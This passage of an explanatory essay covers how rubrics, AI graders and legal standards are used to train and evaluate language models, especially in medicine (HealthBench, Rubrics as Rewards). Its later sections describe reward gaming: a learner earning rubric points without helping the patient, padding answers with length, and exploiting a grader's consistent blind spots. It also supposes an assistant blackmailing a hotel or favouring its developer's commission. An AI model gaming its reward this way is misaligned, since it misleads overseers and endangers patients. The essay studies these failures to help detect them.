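| Legal text | A doctor must take reasonable care | A language model that has learned from statutes and court decisions |

The use of general principles became well known through Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. A language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles. It then compares pairs of answers under the same principles, and its choices, instead of people's, train a reward model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) classes this as a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback and describes it as particularly effective for making models less harmful.

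Recent medical work also uses AI feedback, but with criteria written for each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on such criteria with training on a fixed list of generic ones, such as whether a response is concise and contains correct information. The generic list did worse because it left out what each question required and the mistakes a model was likely to make on it.

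### How a rubric becomes a number

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that experts write for scoring an answer. The usual score is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe harmful content have negative points, so meeting one lowers the score.

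Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about a missed dose. An answer earns 10 points for telling her to inform her clinic and 5 for listing the signs of a blood clot, and it loses 8 for recommending a double dose. An answer that tells her to inform the clinic and take a double dose earns 10 − 8 = 2 of the 15 possible points, for a score of about 0.13.

If the same answer also listed the signs of a clot, it would score 7/15, or 0.47. A safe answer that only listed the signs would score 5/15, or 0.33. So the formula lets thoroughness make up for dangerous advice. A developer can prevent this by giving zero to any answer that contains a dangerous error, or by making the penalty larger than all the other points combined, as Abel and colleagues did with their lava pits.

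Gunjal and colleagues use a different formula. They word the harmful criterion positively ("avoids recommending a double dose") and divide by the sum of all the weights, so the first answer would get 10/23, or 0.43. The two formulas always rank answers to the same question in the same order, but their scores can't be compared directly.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large public collection of medical rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. One gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and the other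 deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Researchers compare its verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same kind, explains in detail. F1 combines two proportions: the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agree with, and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader matches. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Perfect agreement scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5.

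On 3,000 examples, Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 between one physician and another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports a less favourable result on 52 of the English conversations. In this small sample, agreement was 0.667 to 0.674 between the grading models and the physicians, and 0.728 between physicians. Together, the results suggest that a good grading model is about as reliable as one more physician.

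Two physicians who marked the same 911 rubric items for *JHealthBench-L* agreed only moderately, giving the same verdict on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51. Their resulting scores for 78 cases differed by an average of 0.235, where full marks are 1. Such differences partly cancel out in an average over thousands of answers, but they make the score of a single answer hard to trust.

Because grading models are fast, researchers can run studies that would otherwise cost too much. Agnoli and colleagues searched Google for 3,611 HealthBench questions and used a model to grade the AI-written summaries that appeared above the results. The grading took 41,180 verdicts, and none of the team's coders had clinical expertise. At one minute per verdict, a physician would have needed 686 hours and cost about $124,000. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the rubric listed a specific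 false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made that claim.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor to HealthBench for questions that clinicians ask during consultations, documentation and research. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example, in three phases of review. About a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

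Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100 on this benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in a product for clinicians, scored 59.0. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The physicians' score is also strangely low, given that physicians wrote the standard. The rubrics may reward completeness, while doctors are used to writing short answers that leave out what a colleague already knows. In a related point about the first HealthBench, OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

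Physicians also continue to work on these standards. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and that their feedback becomes new rubrics and criteria. If each review took five minutes and physicians were paid $180 an hour, the reviews would have taken about 58,000 hours and cost $10.5 million. OpenAI reports neither the time nor the cost, but the large number of reviews suffices to show that a standard can take a great deal of expert time to maintain even when it is applied automatically.

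### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested whether rubrics could be used to train a model, not just to evaluate one. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The model produced 16 answers to each training question, a grading model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The table shows how the source of the score affected the result.

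| Training signal | Score on HealthBench test questions |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no grading | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model had derived from a good reference answer. If that holds elsewhere, an expert could save more time by writing or approving one answer per case and leaving the rubric to a model. Without the reference answer, the model-written rubrics scored almost four points lower. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed marking with a reference answer, but the difference between 32.0% and 31.7% doesn't support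 that.

For all three rubric results in the table, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one mark out of ten. In the paper's main experiments, this worked better than adding up the points for each criterion, which Gunjal and colleagues call potentially brittle. Adding up points makes a score easy to explain, but it doesn't necessarily give the best reward.

In the model-written rubrics, removing the criteria that name mistakes to avoid did not change the final score, which was 37.2% either way. This is the least encouraging result for constrained tasks. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write such criteria poorly because anticipating the most serious mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. If so, experts should spend their time writing these criteria.

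The paper's best-known figure is a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench from training with rubrics rather than the grader's unaided mark, using a larger set of medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that that model scores highly. A second model, trained on science questions, gained 7% on a multiple-choice test, where writing style can hardly affect the score, so some of the improvement is probably real.

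*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives further evidence that a small amount of expert work can have a large effect. In a non-medical task, training on about 1,000 examples prepared by experts raised a model's score by 8.4 percentage points on a separately written test of following complicated instructions. The paper attributes this partly to experts' skill in setting the difficulty so that the model neither always fails nor always succeeds, and in wording criteria so that a grader interprets them reliably.

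### A hundred expert judgements

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a system that rewrites a user's question as a search query. The researchers work at Vanguard, an investment company that has to search documents in a regulated industry, where only a specialist may be able to judge whether a search was good.

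An expert first looks at about 100 questions with their rewritten versions, grades each from 0 to 2, and explains the grade. The researchers turn the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's meaning (35% of the weight), keeping the important names and dates (25%), being specific (25%), and being a clean, single-line query (15%). A language model then scores every new query from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The reward combines these scores with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer:

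$$R=a\,R_{\text{search}}+(1-a)\sum_{c}w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}$$

where $s_c$ is the score on criterion *c*, $w_c$ is its weight, and *a* sets the balance between the two parts.

Graded scores matter because the system writes eight versions of each query and learns from the differences in their rewards. If a reward only records success or failure, and each version has a 10% chance of success, all eight get the same reward 43% of the time ($0.1^8+0.9^8$), and the system learns nothing from that question.

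| Reward | Questions whose eight versions differ in reward | Answer among first three results |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question used) | – | 71.9% |
| Success or failure of the search | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Bansal and colleagues report improvements of up to 6%, which is the six-point gap between the second and last rows. But the success-or-failure system did worse than using the original question unchanged, and the improvement over the original question is 2.1 points. That improvement is too large to be explained by the choice of 9,000 test questions, though each result comes from a single training run. Graded search results alone gave no benefit, so the gain comes from the rubric.

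It is less clear that the rubric needed an expert. The four criteria are sensible, but someone with no knowledge of finance could have written them, and the study did not compare them with a non-expert's rubric. The test also used general-knowledge questions from a public dataset, not financial documents, so it provides no direct evidence about regulated work. Finally, the study used the same 100 judgements to write the rubric, give the grader examples and check its scores, so the check is weaker than one on fresh cases.

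The study does not report how many expert hours were saved, but the saving was probably in the hundreds, by a rough estimate. At five minutes each, 100 judgements take about eight hours. The realistic alternative is a reward model trained on perhaps 5,000 comparisons, which would take around 400 hours at the same rate. No developer would have an expert judge all 632,000 queries produced in training (eight versions of 79,000 questions), which would take 10,500 hours even at one minute each.

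### Answers that a program can check

Some expert questions have one right answer, which an ordinary program can check without a grading model. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to do medical calculations from patients' notes, such as scoring the risk of a stroke. The model received a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one, so no expert had to read its reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 9.7% to 41.3%.

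The method failed on one of the most relevant tasks, converting a dose of one drug into the equivalent dose of another. Accuracy was 7.5% both before and after training. The model didn't know the equivalences, and even with 12 attempts it found a correct answer to only 3.4% of the training questions, so it hardly ever received a reward. Lin and colleagues also tried having the model study about 2,000 worked examples from all the types of calculation before training it with the reward. The examples alone brought its accuracy on conversions to 75%, and the reward training raised it to 80%. A checkable reward can strengthen a model's use of knowledge it already has, but someone has to supply the knowledge it lacks.

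A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that uses rubrics to penalize faulty steps in mathematics that a check of the final answer would miss. It also cites a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

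A program can check that a learner has applied the hospital's insulin formula correctly, but the only evidence of whether the formula gives the right dose for a particular patient is her blood sugar afterwards.

### Learning standards from law

Statutes and court decisions are standards that are already written, and most are public. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposed teaching them to AI systems, and *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) makes a fuller case for doing so. Both are about using law as a source of examples to learn from, which is separate from who should pay when a system breaks the law.

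1. Nobody can specify in advance what a system should do in every situation. In Boeglin's example, a user asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of a famous motor race, when a room costs $1,000. The request doesn't settle whether the assistant should pay that much or book an equally good, cheaper room in the next city.
2. Law has dealt with the same difficulty between people for centuries. Contracts and statutes have gaps too, and courts fill them with standards such as reasonableness and an agent's duty of loyalty. Loyalty would rule out choosing a room because it earns the assistant's developer a higher commission, and criminal law would rule out blackmailing the hotel for a discount.
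3. A model can learn these standards, because published decisions describe what people did and whether it was lawful. Nay would use lawyers' own labels mainly to test the model, since they are too expensive to make up the bulk of its training data.
4. Law is more legitimate than a list of principles drawn up by a company. In a democracy, elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about its meaning, whereas nobody has the authority to settle disputes about ethics.

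The first premise is hard to dispute. The third is weaker than it looks. People mostly go to court when something has gone wrong, so published decisions contain few examples of ordinary good conduct.

The second premise holds better for some constrained tasks than for others. For the tenant facing eviction, the law determines whether the landlord's notice is valid, so a system that had learned that law would know much of what a housing lawyer knows. For insulin dosing, the test in negligence law is broadly whether the doctor acted as a competent doctor would, and experts are still needed to answer that. A system could learn from law to respect consent and confidentiality, but not how much insulin to give.

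The main objection to the fourth premise is that lawful conduct can still be wrong. In many places a landlord may lawfully evict a tenant who has just come out of hospital, and a passer-by may lawfully watch a stranger drown. Legislatures have also passed unjust laws, such as those requiring racial segregation, and a system that took its standards from them would have learned to segregate. The objections Boeglin expects include the law's flaws and its gaps.

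A defender of law as a standard can reply that legislatures repeal bad laws, that a company's principles may be just as unjust and are harder for the public to change, and that the law only has to serve as a minimum. These are good reasons to include law among a learner's standards. But if law is only a minimum, the learner needs something else for choosing among lawful actions, and most of the difficult choices in expert work are of that kind, such as the choice between four units and five.

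### Blind spots repeated at scale

Bansal and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that a blind spot in a small group of experts can spread into the trained system. For example, if the doctor who writes a rubric never thinks to check whether a patient has been eating, the learner can repeat her mistake with every patient.

Some evidence suggests that even a large group of experts leaves gaps. HealthBench drew on doctors from 60 countries, yet researchers in Japan and China have made their own versions. *ClinConsensus* counts answers that don't fit Chinese guidelines, regulations or access to care as failures. Professional principles also vary. If Expert C in Jafari and colleagues' study had written a chatbot standard alone, every user would have been explicitly reminded that they were talking to an AI.

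Rubrics are easier to inspect and correct than reward models, whose preferences are spread across millions of numbers. A hospital that disagrees with a criterion can read it and delete it. Being able to read the rubric helps much less when a criterion is missing, because a reviewer from the same profession as the rubric's writers may not notice the gap either. Bansal and colleagues recommend checking the rubric again whenever the subject, the documents or the experts change.

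### High scores for poor answers

A learner trained on a rubric may learn to satisfy the criteria without helping the patient. Gunjal and colleagues include a rubric for the case of a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the recommended dose in the reference answer is only about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications.

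The rubric offers 22 points. Five are for the formula, five for recommending 150, four for explaining why the correction should be partial, three for the working, three for using the patient's figures and two for recognizing how severe the condition is. An answer loses one point for ignoring the risk of overcorrection. Under HealthBench's formula, an answer that recommends all 780 and shows full working could score 12/22, or 0.55. A short answer that recommends 150 and explains why scores 9/22, or 0.41. A strict grader might withhold the three points for the working, since that criterion also mentions the reduced dose, but the two answers would then tie at 9/22.

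A longer answer can also score higher because it has more chances to mention something on the rubric, and length can sway an automatic grader in other ways. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

Developers can check for this problem by evaluating the trained system with a method that wasn't used in training. Bansal and colleagues had two other language models, which hadn't seen the rubric, grade the final answers. The average grade rose from 0.743 to 0.755 when the rubric was part of the reward, which suggests a small but real improvement. OpenAI asked a separate panel of physicians to compare answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with answers written by other physicians, over 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated the model's answers higher and found that they missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI ran this study itself, but the result makes it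 less likely that progress on medical rubrics is only an artefact of the rubrics.

Both checks still judge the text, not what happens to a patient who follows it.

### Mistakes by the grader

If a grader randomly overlooks dangerous advice in one case out of ten, an 8-point penalty averages 7.2 points, so training still discourages the advice. If the grader always overlooks it when the answer uses a certain phrase, answers with that phrase receive no penalty. Training will then tend to produce answers that use the phrase, much as the learner in Road Runner found the corner of the screen that the Blocker didn't recognize as dangerous. Measures of agreement such as macro-F1 don't distinguish random errors from consistent ones, so a grader can match physicians well on ordinary answers and still be unsafe to train against.

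Graders may also share a bias. All four AI judges, for example, were more lenient than the stricter clinician. HealthBench adds a conflict of interest, because an OpenAI model grades other OpenAI models. *JHealthBench-L* has each grader mark the items three times and rejects it as unreliable if it gives the same verdict on less than 90% of them. To guard against partiality, it also reports how a model ranks under a second grader when the first grader comes from the same developer as the model.

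Rubrics reduce some of the error in a model's judgments. Gunjal and colleagues had models of different sizes choose between an answer that a practitioner had approved and a deliberately damaged version of it. Every model chose correctly more often when given the rubric, and the smallest models improved most.

A developer can catch more of the remaining mistakes by having physicians regularly re-mark the highest-scoring answers, because errors that the learner has begun to exploit will be concentrated among them. Re-marking 500 answers at five minutes each would cost about $7,500 at $180 an hour.
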